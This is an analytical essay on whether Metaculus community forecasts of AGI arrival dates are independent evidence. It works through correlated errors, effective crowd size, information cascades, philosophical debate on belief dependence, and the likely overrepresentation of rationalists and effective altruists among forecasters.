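# Are community AGI forecasts independent evidence, or an echo of who forecasts?

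## What the platform medians are, and what independence would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most mental work. Researchers disagree widely about when it will arrive. Forecasting platforms, where members of the public put probabilities on future events, offer one estimate by combining the forecasts of hundreds or thousands of people into a single date. Metaculus, one such platform, reports in *Less Noise, More Truth* that its AGI question is among the most cited on the site.

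How useful a median date is depends partly on how independently the forecasters arrived at their estimates. If a thousand people each study the question and make different mistakes, those mistakes can offset one another. This mostly won't happen if they took their views from the same few writers, however many people answer.

### How an AGI question works

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of technologies such as AI. Lehmann (2025), in *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform*, dates the launch to 2015 and counts more than two million forecasts since. Unlike traders in a prediction market, Metaculus users buy no shares and stake no money. They enter probabilities, which the platform scores once the outcome is known.

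Two Metaculus questions supply most of the AGI dates in this debate. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), posted in January 2020, concerns a modest kind of general system. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), posted that August, uses a stricter test that includes robotic ability. Anyone who signs up can answer either question without proof of expertise.

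Each answer is a probability distribution over dates. Users shape a curve with sliders and can combine up to five humps with different weights. Somebody who thinks that present methods will either succeed within a few years or stall for decades can therefore draw a hump for each outcome. The calendar runs to about 2200, and users can also assign probability to later dates. In August 2025, the combined forecast on the stricter question had 1.4% of its probability after 2199. Users can redraw or withdraw their curves at any time. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that, if the question ever resolves, the score depends on how much probability density the curve placed on the true date.

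Metaculus then computes a "community prediction", which it describes as a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight and leaves bots out by default. A weighted median is the point with half of the total weight on either side, so extreme answers have little effect on it. A forecaster who answers 2190 pulls it no later than one with the same weight who answers 2060, as long as both answers are later than the median. The recency weighting lets the median follow changes in opinion before every earlier forecaster has updated, but it also means that 1,800 forecasters do not all count equally.

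Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, but for questions from 2020 that period ended long ago. A newcomer now sees the current estimate at the top of the page, and the forecast table shows the community's quartiles beside an empty column for the user's own. Below the estimate are news links and a list of "key factors" that users vote on. The list probably shouldn't be taken very seriously, since in a copy of the page from 30 October 2025 the top factor was a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27 votes, and an AI's admission to an arts university in Vienna had 22. There are also hundreds of comments, where the platform encourages forecasters to explain their reasoning so that they learn from each other. Users can hide the community prediction in their settings, but those who don't will see it while making their own forecasts. Because recent forecasts get the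 most weight, people who could see the community prediction count for more than those who forecast before it was revealed.

### The current medians

These were the figures when Metaculus listed its AGI questions on 26 October 2026:

| Question | Median | Middle half of the distribution | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "weakly general" AI system | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | about 1,800 |
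| First general AI system | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 | about 1,900 |

A year earlier the same two questions had stood at October 2027 and June 2033.

The median is the date when the combined curve reaches 50%. The quartiles also come from the combined curve, so the range in the third column describes the crowd's joint uncertainty. It doesn't reliably show how much forecasters disagree, because a thousand people who all drew the same wide curve would produce a wide range without disagreeing.

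The lower quartile in the first row, 23 September 2026, was about a month in the past when the copy was made, so the combined forecast put a quarter of its probability on dates that had already passed. Metaculus dates an event from when the criteria are met, even if the ruling comes later, and some forecasters may believe that an existing system already qualifies. Others may have drawn a curve a year or two ago and never updated it, and the median doesn't distinguish these stale forecasts from considered ones.

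Each question also has its own test for AGI, which may help explain the three-year gap between the rows. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that differing criteria may explain why the prediction market Manifold gives different dates from Metaculus. Forecasters on two platforms can therefore give different dates even when they expect the same developments.

### The dispute

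Critics can object that the number of forecasters overstates the range of opinion behind these medians, even if the forecasters are sensible. If most of the 1,900 move in the same circles, read the same essays and look at the same number on the screen before they answer, their forecasts may reflect only a handful of views. Neither AGI question has resolved, so nobody has yet lost points on either one for following the others.

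Defenders point to the crowd's record. Metaculus reports that its community prediction placed in the 99.5th percentile in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024 in a yearly forecasting contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis of yes-or-no questions on the platform, compared the whole crowd with groups of five to thirty people chosen for their past performance. The small groups almost always did worse on average than the whole crowd. Ordinary users therefore seem to have contributed something on those questions, since merely repeating the leading forecasters would have added nothing.

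But neither result concerns a date that may lie years away, and the platform has done poorly on some questions. Lehmann examined 13 questions about exchange rates, most of them on whether a currency would lose more than 15% of its value in 2022. He compared the platform's combined forecast (a version that favoured users with good records) with a random walk, a statistical model that takes today's rate and adds noise. The crowd did worse, with a mean squared error of 0.073 against the random walk's 0.042.

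Metaculus says in its FAQ that individual biases generally balance out, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". The two sides disagree about whether AGI forecasters meet that condition.

### Four ways to depend on one another

People in this argument often mean different things by "independent." Forecasts can depend on each other through shared evidence, shared methods and assumptions, copying or deference, and selection into the pool.

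Shared evidence is the least worrying of these. In November 2026 the AI commentator thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, described many people revising their dates after a single report from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They included the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano. When informed people learn the same thing in the same week, their forecasts should move together. Ignoring the report would make their forecasts more independent but less accurate.

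Shared methods are harder to spot because the forecasters may never have met. Suppose one forecaster tracks scores on mathematics problems and another tracks the length of programming tasks that AI can finish. If both extend a straight line through past results to find the year AI reaches human level, a change in the pace of progress will make both forecasts wrong, even though they use different data. In the same post, thezvi asks, with some impatience, whether readers were really so sensitive to the exact points on one capability graph. Many forecasts may depend on the assumption that a particular graph measures the right thing.

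When forecasters copy or defer to others, one person's forecast becomes an input to another's. A user may nudge their curve towards the median just because it is visible, or adopt a respected researcher's date without examining the argument for it. Deferring can be reasonable for the individual, since experts know more, but it adds no information to the pool and counts the expert's mistakes twice.

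Real episodes mix evidence and deference. thezvi also asks whether people needed METR's word before they believed what the AI companies were already saying about their own pace. A forecaster who moved because the report contained new measurements was responding to evidence, while one who moved because METR had vouched for a familiar claim was at least partly deferring. Both would shift the Metaculus forecast towards an earlier date, so a sudden common movement of the median is weak evidence for either explanation.

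Selection can shift the median even if forecasters have no contact with each other. Suppose people who expect AGI soon find the question more interesting and are more likely to answer it. The median would then be earlier than the median of everyone who might have answered, even if each forecaster reasoned from sound evidence. Participation varies widely even among questions about AGI. On the October page, about 1,900 people had forecast when general AI would arrive, 357 had forecast the delay between weak AGI and superintelligence, and 29 had forecast the level of American inequality five years after AGI. Outsiders usually know little about these people. Lehmann, for example, could find out nothing about the forecasters in his study beyond their predictions.

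An example in the Metaculus FAQ, meant to explain withdrawals, also shows that the median can move just because the group of forecasters changes. Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the median is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, the median drops to 50%, even though no one has changed their mind.

### Correlated forecasts and correlated errors

Agreement alone does not show which of these produced it. For example, a caller might ask ten guests at each of two hotels for the temperature outside, which is 4°C at both. At the first hotel, every guest reads the same accurate thermometer by the door and answers 4. The second hotel has no thermometer, so the first guest guesses 11 and the other nine repeat it. The caller hears ten identical answers from each hotel, and in both cases the last nine add nothing to the first. But the second group is seven degrees off, because its members share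 a guess instead of an accurate thermometer.

The value of a crowd's forecast depends on whether its members' errors are correlated, where an error is the gap between a forecast and what happens. The forecasts themselves can be correlated simply because they follow the truth. Suppose four events will occur in 2027, 2035, 2050 and 2070. One forecaster answers 2029, 2037, 2048 and 2068, and another answers 2029, 2033, 2052 and 2068. The correlation between their forecasts is close to 1, but their errors are uncorrelated. Each forecast is off by two years. The first forecaster is late, late, early and early, while the second is late, early, late and early, so knowing which way one missed doesn't help predict which way the other did. Their average is exactly right on two of the four events and no worse than either forecaster on the other two, which is the benefit people hope to get from a crowd.

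A shared bias is different from copying. Suppose every hotel guest has a thermometer from a factory that prints the scale five degrees too high, and each thermometer also has an independent random error of about a degree. Averaging ten readings removes most of the random error, but the five-degree error remains however many guests there are. Now suppose the guests have no thermometers and all repeat the guess of whoever comes down first. That person guesses seven degrees too warm on Monday and six too cold on Tuesday, and over a month the errors cancel. The guesses have no lasting bias, but on any given morning all ten guests are wrong in the same direction.

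Someone who can compare enough past forecasts with the outcomes can estimate a steady bias and subtract it. This doesn't work for errors that forecasters share but that vary from one question to the next. Each AGI question will produce only one true date, so if the median turns out to be eight years too early, that single miss will not show whether the pool always leans early or its members happened to err together this time. Only a series of other, already resolved questions could help tell the two apart.

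Forecasters can make the same error without echoing one another. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) scored predictions against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters (people selected for their strong records in forecasting tournaments), the general public, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected slower progress than occurred. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Groups as different as superforecasters and the public probably did not copy their mistake from one another. They may have shared a cautious assumption, or progress may have been faster than the evidence of early 2025 gave anyone reason to expect. A surprise of that sort pushes everyone's errors in the same direction, including those of people who worked entirely alone.

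## The mathematics of a crowd whose errors are correlated

An average of many forecasts can be much less precise when the forecasters' errors are correlated than when they are independent. Suppose n people each forecast the date of an event. Over many such questions, each person's errors average zero and have variance σ² (the average squared error). Any two people's errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are always identical.

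The error of the average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of that sum has n terms of σ², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each person paired with each other person. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The term (1 − ρ)/n shrinks as people join. The ρ added to it doesn't depend on n, so the average of even an infinitely large crowd has a variance of ρσ².

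If m people had independent errors, their average would have variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance above gives the number of independent forecasters who would do as well as the correlated crowd:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Forecasters | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 3.3 |
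| 1,900 | 95 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Ceiling | 100 | 20 | 3.3 |

About 1,900 people have answered Metaculus's stricter AGI question. If their errors had a correlation of 0.05, they would be equivalent to about 20 independent forecasters, and at 0.3 they would be equivalent to 3.3. A correlation of 0.05 is so weak that one person's errors would account for only a quarter of one percent of the variance in another's, too little to notice when comparing two forecasters. It has a large effect here because it adds up across the roughly 1.8 million pairs that 1,900 people form.

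If a typical individual misses by ten years, the average of 1,900 people's forecasts would typically miss by under three months if their errors were independent. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.05, the average typically misses by 2.2 years, and if ρ is 0.3, by 5.5 years.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very rapidly. They worked mainly with errors that follow a multivariate normal distribution. In the table's last column, an eleventh forecaster would add about a twentieth of what an independent forecaster would. These values of ρ are only illustrations, since estimating ρ for real forecasters requires questions that have resolved.

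In real crowds, the correlation varies from pair to pair. The formula still holds with the average correlation over all pairs, as long as everyone's variance is equal, and a small bloc can raise that average enough to greatly reduce the effective number. Suppose 190 of the 1,900 forecasters all submit the same person's forecast and everyone else is independent. The average correlation is only about 0.01, but the effective number drops to 95. Most of this loss comes from counting the copied forecast 190 times. Somebody who knew which 190 people shared a forecast could count them as one forecaster and recover the precision of 1,711 independent people.

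### Medians and shared bias

Metaculus publishes a median instead of an average, but this makes little difference when errors are correlated. Each person's error can be split into a part that everybody shares, with variance ρσ², and a personal part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part moves every forecast, and therefore the median, by the same number of years. Only the personal parts can cancel. If they follow a normal distribution, the median of a large crowd of n people has a variance of about σ²[ρ + 1.57(1 − ρ)/n]. For 1,900 people and a ρ of 0.05, the effective number of independent forecasters is 19.7 with a median, compared with 19.8 with an average.

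The median does help against a minority with extreme views. Suppose 190 of 1,900 forecasters all give a date 50 years later than the central estimate of the rest. They move the average five years later, but they move the median only about 1.4 years if the other forecasts have a standard deviation of ten years. This protection ends when the bloc holds more than half of the weight, because the median then falls inside the bloc.

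Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces the effective number of forecasters even when errors are independent. If 100 recent forecasters out of 1,900 held half of the weight, the effective number would be about 380 with independent errors. But with ρ at 0.05, the same weighting would only lower the effective number from 20 to 19, so the correlation matters far more than the weighting.

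None of these variances include bias, because variance measures scatter around the average error. If the average error is b years instead of zero, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

and b² doesn't shrink when people join, just as the hotel guests' misprinted thermometers stayed five degrees out however many of them were read. The effective number can be 1,900 while everybody leans eight years early, so a high effective number is no guarantee of accuracy.

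### When everyone has read the same report

People can have highly correlated errors without copying one another or reasoning badly. Suppose nine people have all read the same public report on AI progress, and each also has a private clue from their own work. Each of these ten signals equals the true date plus an independent error with variance 1. All nine people forecast the midpoint of their two signals, which is the right forecast because the two are equally precise.

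The average of the nine forecasts gives the report a weight of 1/2, because everyone gave it half of their forecast. Each private clue gets 1/18. Somebody who could see all ten signals would weight each of them at 1/10. The crowd therefore gives the report five times the weight it deserves, and the average has a variance of

(1/2)² + 9 × (1/18)² = 0.278

against 0.1 for the best combination. Each person alone has a variance of 0.5, so the nine are worth 0.5/0.278 = 1.8 independent forecasters. The general formula agrees, since any two of these forecasts have an error correlation of 0.5, and 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) is also 1.8.

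Recruiting more people barely helps. With 1,900 readers of the same report, the average still gives the report half of the weight, and the effective number rises only to 2. Someone who could pool the readers' 1,900 private clues with the report would get an estimate with a variance of about 0.0005. The effective number can therefore be low even when people collectively know a lot, because the average wastes most of what they know.

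In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), Palley and Soll propose recovering some of that knowledge by asking each person for a forecast and a guess at everyone else's average forecast. The guesses help because people know that others have seen the public information too. In the nine-person case, I may not know your private clue, but I know that you read the report. My best guess at your forecast therefore gives the report a weight of 3/4 and my own clue 1/4.

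Suppose the report points to 2031 and the private clues average 2041. The forecasts then average 2036, and the guesses about others average 2033.5. The best estimate from all ten signals is 2040. Because the guesses are closer to the report than the forecasts are, the gap between the two averages shows whether the private clues point to a later or earlier date than the report. Palley and Soll's method, called pivoting, moves the estimate away from the guesses.

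How far to move the estimate depends on how much information people share. Here the exact adjustment is 1.6 times the 2.5-year gap, which gives 2040. When nobody knows the mix of shared and private information, a simpler version called the minimal pivot moves the estimate by the gap, to 2038.5. This cuts the report's weight from 1/2 to 1/4 and the variance from 0.278 to 0.125, which is most of the possible reduction.

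In *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, Palley tested the idea in three experiments, one with controlled amounts of shared and private information and two on real-world forecasts. He concluded that minimal pivoting could significantly outperform the crowd's average. In an experiment about the bias of a coin, Palley and Soll found that the method helped most when the coin was close to fair and less when it was heavily biased. In *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), Rilling argues for a more aggressive correction than the minimal pivot.

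Any of these corrections would be hard to use on a question that already displays the median, because users asked to guess the average forecast could just type in the number they see. Forecasters would also need to know which parts of their evidence others share, and they may not realise that a "private" insight came from an essay that half the pool has read.

### How a sequence of forecasts can stop adding information

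The nine people above answered without seeing one another's forecasts. When people answer in turn and can see earlier answers, useful information may never enter the pool. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch modelled this process in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), and Abhijit Banerjee independently published a related model the same year.

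Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol answer in turn, yes or no, whether AGI will arrive before 2035. At the start, both answers are equally likely to be right. Each person gets a private clue that is right 70% of the time. They can see earlier answers but not the clues behind them.

Ann follows her clue and says yes, so Bob can infer that her clue pointed to yes. If his clue also points to yes, he says yes. If it points to no, the two clues cancel and he flips a coin. Suppose he says yes. Carol now knows that Ann's clue pointed to yes and that Bob's probably did. Even if her own clue points to no, she should put the probability of yes at about 57%, so she says yes whatever her clue is.

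The fourth person therefore learns nothing about Carol's clue from her answer. They are in the same position as Carol was, so they also say yes, and so does everyone after them. This is an information cascade. A thousand people might agree, but together their answers give no more information than Ann's and Bob's did.

If each clue is right with probability p, the chance that the crowd settles on the right answer is p(p + 1)/[2(1 − p + p²)]. For p = 0.7 this is about 75%, only slightly better than the 70% each person would reach alone. If people could see each other's clues instead of their answers, a large crowd would almost certainly get it right.

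Cascades break easily because so little information supports them. Suppose somebody publishes one new clue, also 70% reliable, that points to no. The next person's own clue can again affect their answer, even if a million people have already said yes.

The order of answers matters too. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of later work on these models, considers a first speaker whose clue is slightly more reliable than everyone else's. Bob then has no reason to flip a coin, so he follows her. Everyone after him does the same, and the whole crowd's answer depends on one clue. The survey notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from least to most senior, which kept the most senior from influencing the rest.

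Forecasting platforms usually ask for a probability or a date, which reveals much more information than a yes or no. If Ann, Bob and Carol reported probabilities, Ann would say 70%. Bob would say 84% if his clue agreed with hers and 50% if it didn't, so anyone could work out his clue from his answer. If Bob said 84%, Carol would say 93% or 70%, depending on her clue. Her clue would always affect her answer, so no cascade would start. As Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in the survey, cascades don't occur while people's actions respond to their private information.

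Cascades can form even when people choose from a continuous scale. In Banerjee's model, people choose any number between 0 and 1 and are rewarded only if they hit the true value exactly. If an earlier choice has some chance of being exactly right, copying it is better than adjusting it slightly, so people can converge on a wrong number. Metaculus's scoring is less like this, because a forecaster can gain from shifting their probability curve a little.

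Rounding can also hide weak clues. The survey describes a version where people choose from evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, and larger errors are penalized more. With clues that are right 70% of the time, going from three options to five cut the crowd's eventual typical error from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But with clues that are right only 51% of the time, 49 options worked no better than three. Each person's private evidence about the date of AGI is probably weak, so it may not change a forecast that is rounded to the nearest five years. A newcomer who looks only at the median also can't work back to the individual forecasts, as Carol could from Bob's.

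Even when every answer reveals its clue, weighting all the answers equally can waste information. Suppose nine people forecast a date in turn, each with an equally precise clue of variance 1, and each correctly averages their own clue with all the earlier ones. The ninth forecast weights all nine clues equally and has a variance of 0.111. The average of the nine forecasts has a variance of 0.187, because the first clue feeds into every forecast and gets 31% of the weight, while the last gets about 1%. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which should help here as long as later forecasters have absorbed what came before and added something.

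### Whether a follower's agreement is evidence

Most Metaculus users fall somewhere between Carol, who ignores her own clue, and the ideal forecaster, who combines everything correctly. Many have probably adopted part of somebody else's view after some thought. Philosophers have argued for two decades about how much such a person's agreement should count.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether it matters how many other experts take each side. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are therefore as accurate as the guru, but a novice who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs.

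Goldman supports this with Bayes' rule. Suppose a novice learns that expert X believes a hypothesis H. The strength of this evidence is the probability that X would believe H if it were true, divided by the probability that X would believe it if it were false. If Y believes H too, the novice multiplies this ratio by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

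For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y adopts X's opinions 80% of the time whether they are true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

Y's agreement with X adds evidence for H if Y is more likely to agree when H is true than when it is false. Suppose X has an 80% chance of believing H if H is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Starting from even odds, X's belief raises the probability of H to 80%. Y then reads X's argument, and has a 90% chance of accepting it if H is true and a 45% chance if H is false. Y's agreement doubles the odds and raises the probability to 89%. Agreement from an independent expert as reliable as X would have raised it to 94%. Y's agreement is evidence even though Y got the idea entirely from X, because Y had some chance of noticing a mistake.

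Goldman accepts that agreement among more scientists deserves more weight when a novice can reasonably expect them to criticise each other. But a smaller group can outweigh a bigger one if its members are more reliable or less dependent on one another. He says that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, this would not make their view more credible to a novice who knew how each group forms its beliefs.

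Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but rejects the principle that non-independent opinions add nothing. He argues that Goldman's formal argument rests on an "illegitimate assumption" and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. He adds that if the principle fails, this also matters for how people should treat rumours.

Jennifer Lackey, another critic, distinguishes followers who use their own judgement from those who merely parrot. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, sets out Lackey's argument with an example in which Chad copies an answer from Beth in a logic exam. If Chad looks for mistakes before copying, his agreement makes the answer more likely to be right. His agreement can also count if he only checks whether Beth is good at logic, since an onlooker who was unsure about Beth learns that Chad trusts her. If Chad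 copies mindlessly, Lackey says, his opinion counts for nothing because he is irrational, so no special principle about dependence is needed to dismiss it.

I think Barnett's reply is the most useful part of this dispute for AGI forecasts, because it involves no copying. He imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. Dawn uses its head movements instead, which are also 90% reliable. If the millions say the chicken is male and Dawn says it's female, an onlooker should think the two equally likely. The millions are rational and may have discovered their method separately, but their agreement was certain in advance, so together they count as one judge. Forecasters who all extend the same capability graph are in a similar position, though they don't agree perfectly because they make different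 choices along the way.

Barnett proposes that one belief depends completely on another if an onlooker who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty. This definition handles Lackey's cases. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, and Chad catches and corrects half of her mistakes without adding new ones. If they agree, their answer is right with probability 10/11, compared with 5/6 for Beth alone. Their agreement is informative because the onlooker couldn't have been sure of it in advance. If Chad instead tests Beth's general ability and then copies her answer, an onlooker who already knows she passed learns nothing more from his agreement.

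A forecaster can be hard to predict and still add no information. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad flips a coin to decide whether to copy Beth or an equally good student. He is as reliable as they are, and nobody can predict his answer, but anyone who has seen both of theirs learns only how the coin landed. Someone who adopts the majority view of three reliable friends may be more accurate than any of them, but also adds nothing. Similarly, a Metaculus user who always enters the community median could build an excellent record without contributing any information.

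An AGI forecaster who started from someone else's essay can therefore still improve the crowd's estimate, if they would have been less likely to accept the essay's date if it were wrong. But the people who reject the date have to submit forecasts too. Suppose that many people read an essay predicting AGI by 2030, and that those who find a flaw in it lose interest and never forecast. Everyone who does forecast agrees with the essay, and would have done so whether or not it was sound. An outsider can't learn anything from their agreement, however carefully they checked the essay, without knowing how many readers dropped out.

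## Who forecasts on AGI questions

Very little information about who forecasts on AGI questions is public, so outsiders can't easily tell which readers of an essay never forecast. Orr (2025), in *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts*, studied how Metaculus users predicted the peak of a COVID-19 wave. He put the community at about 15,000 forecasters and noted that the platform collects no demographic data on them. He also couldn't get a summary of his participants' past accuracy. The ages, jobs, and nationalities of the roughly 1,900 people who forecast on the stricter AGI question are therefore unknown, and so are their views on AI before they signed up.

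Metaculus sometimes surveys its users. *Sharing Metaculus Community Survey Results* (christian, 2023) announced one set of results on 27 April 2023. The takeaways Metaculus listed were about the website, such as that users wanted multiple-choice questions and liked pairs of conditional questions. The full results were a separate download. A survey like this would be an unreliable guide to who forecasts on AGI questions, because it was also open to people who had only read forecasts. Staff also advertised it where critics would expect to find a particular kind of forecaster, with christian posting the invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum and Williams posting it on LessWrong.

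Some forecasting projects have much more data on their participants. BITSS's *Emerging benefits and insights from a year of forecasting* describes a platform where people predict the results of social science studies. About 48% of its 1,743 users were graduate students or postdocs, and 26% were faculty. Of those who had made predictions, 64% were economists. *ForecastBench* (2024) cites an earlier description of superforecasters by Mellers and colleagues, in which 83% were men, 74% were US citizens and the average age was 40.

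*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey of machine learning researchers, sent to all 2,652 people who had published at two major conferences in 2018. Only 524 responded, but the survey's organisers had the full list, so they could compare the people who answered with the people who didn't. An open platform such as Metaculus has no list of people invited to answer, so nobody can make the same comparison between those who forecast on a question and those who never click on it.

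### Overlap with rationalists and effective altruists

Critics of the AGI medians usually have two overlapping communities in mind. Rationalists gather around LessWrong and discuss probability, reasoning and the dangers of AI. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many rank AI risk among the world's most important problems. Many AI-safety researchers belong to one or both. The communities' combined share of the forecasters matters because a bloc with half or more of the weight can control the median.

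The most visible link is the yearly contest that Metaculus runs with Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, which many rationalists read. In *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, Alexander wrote that the previous year's contest had more than 4,500 forecasters on 33 questions. In *Open Thread 419*, he congratulated the winner of what seems to be the same contest on coming first out of 2,975 participants. He didn't define either count. If the contest worked like the following year's, described in *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, the 2,975 were probably the ranked participants, and the 4,500 included people who joined too late to be ranked. The 2026 contest ranks people on their forecasts as of 17 January, though they can keep forecasting after that.

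Both figures are larger than the number of people on either AGI question, so the contest could have supplied nearly all of the AGI forecasters or hardly any. Its questions resolve within a year, and someone who came to predict an approval rating had no particular need to predict AGI too. The backgrounds of the top finishers are also inconclusive. The winner, Peter Wildeford, is a leader at two effective altruist organisations, but Alexander wrote that he didn't know the next four finishers.

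Funding connects the platform to effective altruism more directly. According to *Metaculus*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's topic guide, the platform had received $5.6 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy by August 2022, and over $300,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Grants like these can affect which questions a platform publishes. In a post on the same forum, Metaculus named AI, biosecurity, climate change and nuclear risk as its focus, a list that closely matches effective altruist concerns. But grants to the company don't show who makes the forecasts.

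The forum's role in recruitment probably matters more than the grants. The entry lists more than a hundred posts about Metaculus, including many by staff announcing tournaments and at least two reporting the platform's AGI forecasts. Forum readers therefore had regular reminders that the AGI questions existed. But Metaculus has also recruited elsewhere. The same list includes a contest with the investment firm Bridgewater and a flu-forecasting challenge in support of the US Centers for Disease Control.

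Some prize winners have also donated their winnings. FSO, posting for Metaculus, reported that users gave $21,966.07 to effective altruist funds and organisations between January 2023 and August 2025. The post names about 95 donors and mentions another 61 anonymous ones, so the average donor gave roughly $140. These donations suggest that some successful forecasters sympathise with effective altruism. It's harder to say what share of winners they are, because FSO gave no total for the prizes paid. Metaculus advertised $120,000 in prizes for just one series of AI forecasting bot contests in 2024, so the donations may be a small fraction of the total.

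Prize winners are also a small and unusually skilled part of the user base. Giving to these charities doesn't imply any particular view about AI, since eight of the ten most-supported organisations work on global poverty, health or animal welfare.

Surveys of neighbouring communities come closer to measuring what individuals believe, but they don't specifically sample the people who forecast on AGI questions. In LessWrong's *2022 Survey Results*, 47.8% of respondents said they had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey. This confirms that the two readerships overlap, at least among the 186 people who answered (the 2016 survey had 3,083). The share of Astral Codex Ten readers who use LessWrong could be much smaller, since the blog may have a far larger audience. Relating this overlap to the AGI questions would also require knowing how many of the blog's readers enter the contest and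 how many contestants go on to forecast AGI.

*Survey Results Pt. 4* reports how users of the prediction market Manifold answered Newcomb's problem. In the problem, a very reliable brain scanner predicts whether you will take only a closed box or also take an open one containing $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the scanner predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. In the survey, 129 people would take only the closed box, 13 would take both and 11 were undecided, whereas professional philosophers lean slightly towards taking both. The survey's author had expected taking only the closed box to be more popular, because people on rationalist sites favour it, but not by almost ten to one.

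So Manifold users may well have absorbed a good deal of rationalist thinking, but people who share a culture, and even its answer to a puzzle about boxes, can still make different forecasts. In the same survey, respondents disagreed widely about AI risk. One put the chance that everyone dies at 90%, with a median timeline of eight years. Another ruled out a rogue superhuman intelligence for the next hundred years.

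Manifold is also a different site from Metaculus, and some of its users dislike the association. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, by a Metaculus user with a 400-day streak on Manifold, calls Manifold a weird form of social media and denies that it expresses a "collective EA or rationalist consciousness".

These ties make it likely that rationalists and effective altruists are heavily overrepresented on the AGI questions compared with the general public. They don't show how much of the weight the two communities hold. At 30%, other people could still largely determine the median, but at 70% they mostly couldn't.

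The people who regularly comment on questions may be quite unlike those whose forecasts make up the median, so comments are a poor guide to who forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) found that half of the ten highest-ranked Metaculus forecasters commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they forecast on, while one commented on 60%. A top forecaster said he had cut back on commenting, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realising that it was better for him not to share. The paper does suggest that forecasters were a close group at the time, since it warns that the problems it describes might get worse if the community grew and became "less tightly knit".

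### Who answers, and who comes back

Selection can occur even if forecasters don't share a community. Metaculus users forecast "at their leisure", as Lehmann puts it, and as often as they like. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 has a reason to open the question, because the answer affects their career and perhaps their savings. Someone who expects it in 2075 may never think to look, and would have to wait about half a century for their score. A sceptic who finds the median absurd may log in just to disagree with it, which would partly offset this bias, but the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly.

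Even mild selection can noticeably shift the median. Suppose that the dates expected by all potential forecasters follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation σ of ten years. Suppose also that the chance of answering falls by a constant proportion with each later year, so that it is proportional to e^(−kx) for somebody who expects AGI in year x. The dates of those who do answer then follow another normal distribution, with the same standard deviation and a mean of

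2050 − kσ²

If people are a quarter less likely to answer for every ten years later they expect AGI, k is about 0.029 and the mean moves to 2047. If they are half as likely to answer, the mean moves to 2043. The median moves by the same amount, because the mean and median of a normal distribution are equal.

Recency weighting can have the same effect. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, so people who return to update keep more of their weight than people who answer only once. Suppose that people who expect AGI later return less often, and that this also reduces a forecaster's weight by a quarter for each extra ten years in their expected date. The median then moves from 2047 to 2044, even though nobody has changed their mind.

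The standard deviation stays at ten years throughout, so the answers alone would not reveal the bias. Recruiting more people through the same process wouldn't help, because the whole pool shares the bias.

All of these rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones for the AGI questions. In Orr's data, though, users returned very unevenly. After he removed unusable entries, 39 people had made 401 forecasts about the COVID-19 peak, with a mean of about ten each but a median of three. The 20 least active people therefore made at most 60 of the 401. Each user has only one standing forecast in the community prediction, so frequent updaters don't get extra votes, but their forecasts stay fresh. Orr's tournament lasted about two months, whereas the AGI questions have been open since 2020, so their forecasts have had far more time to go stale.

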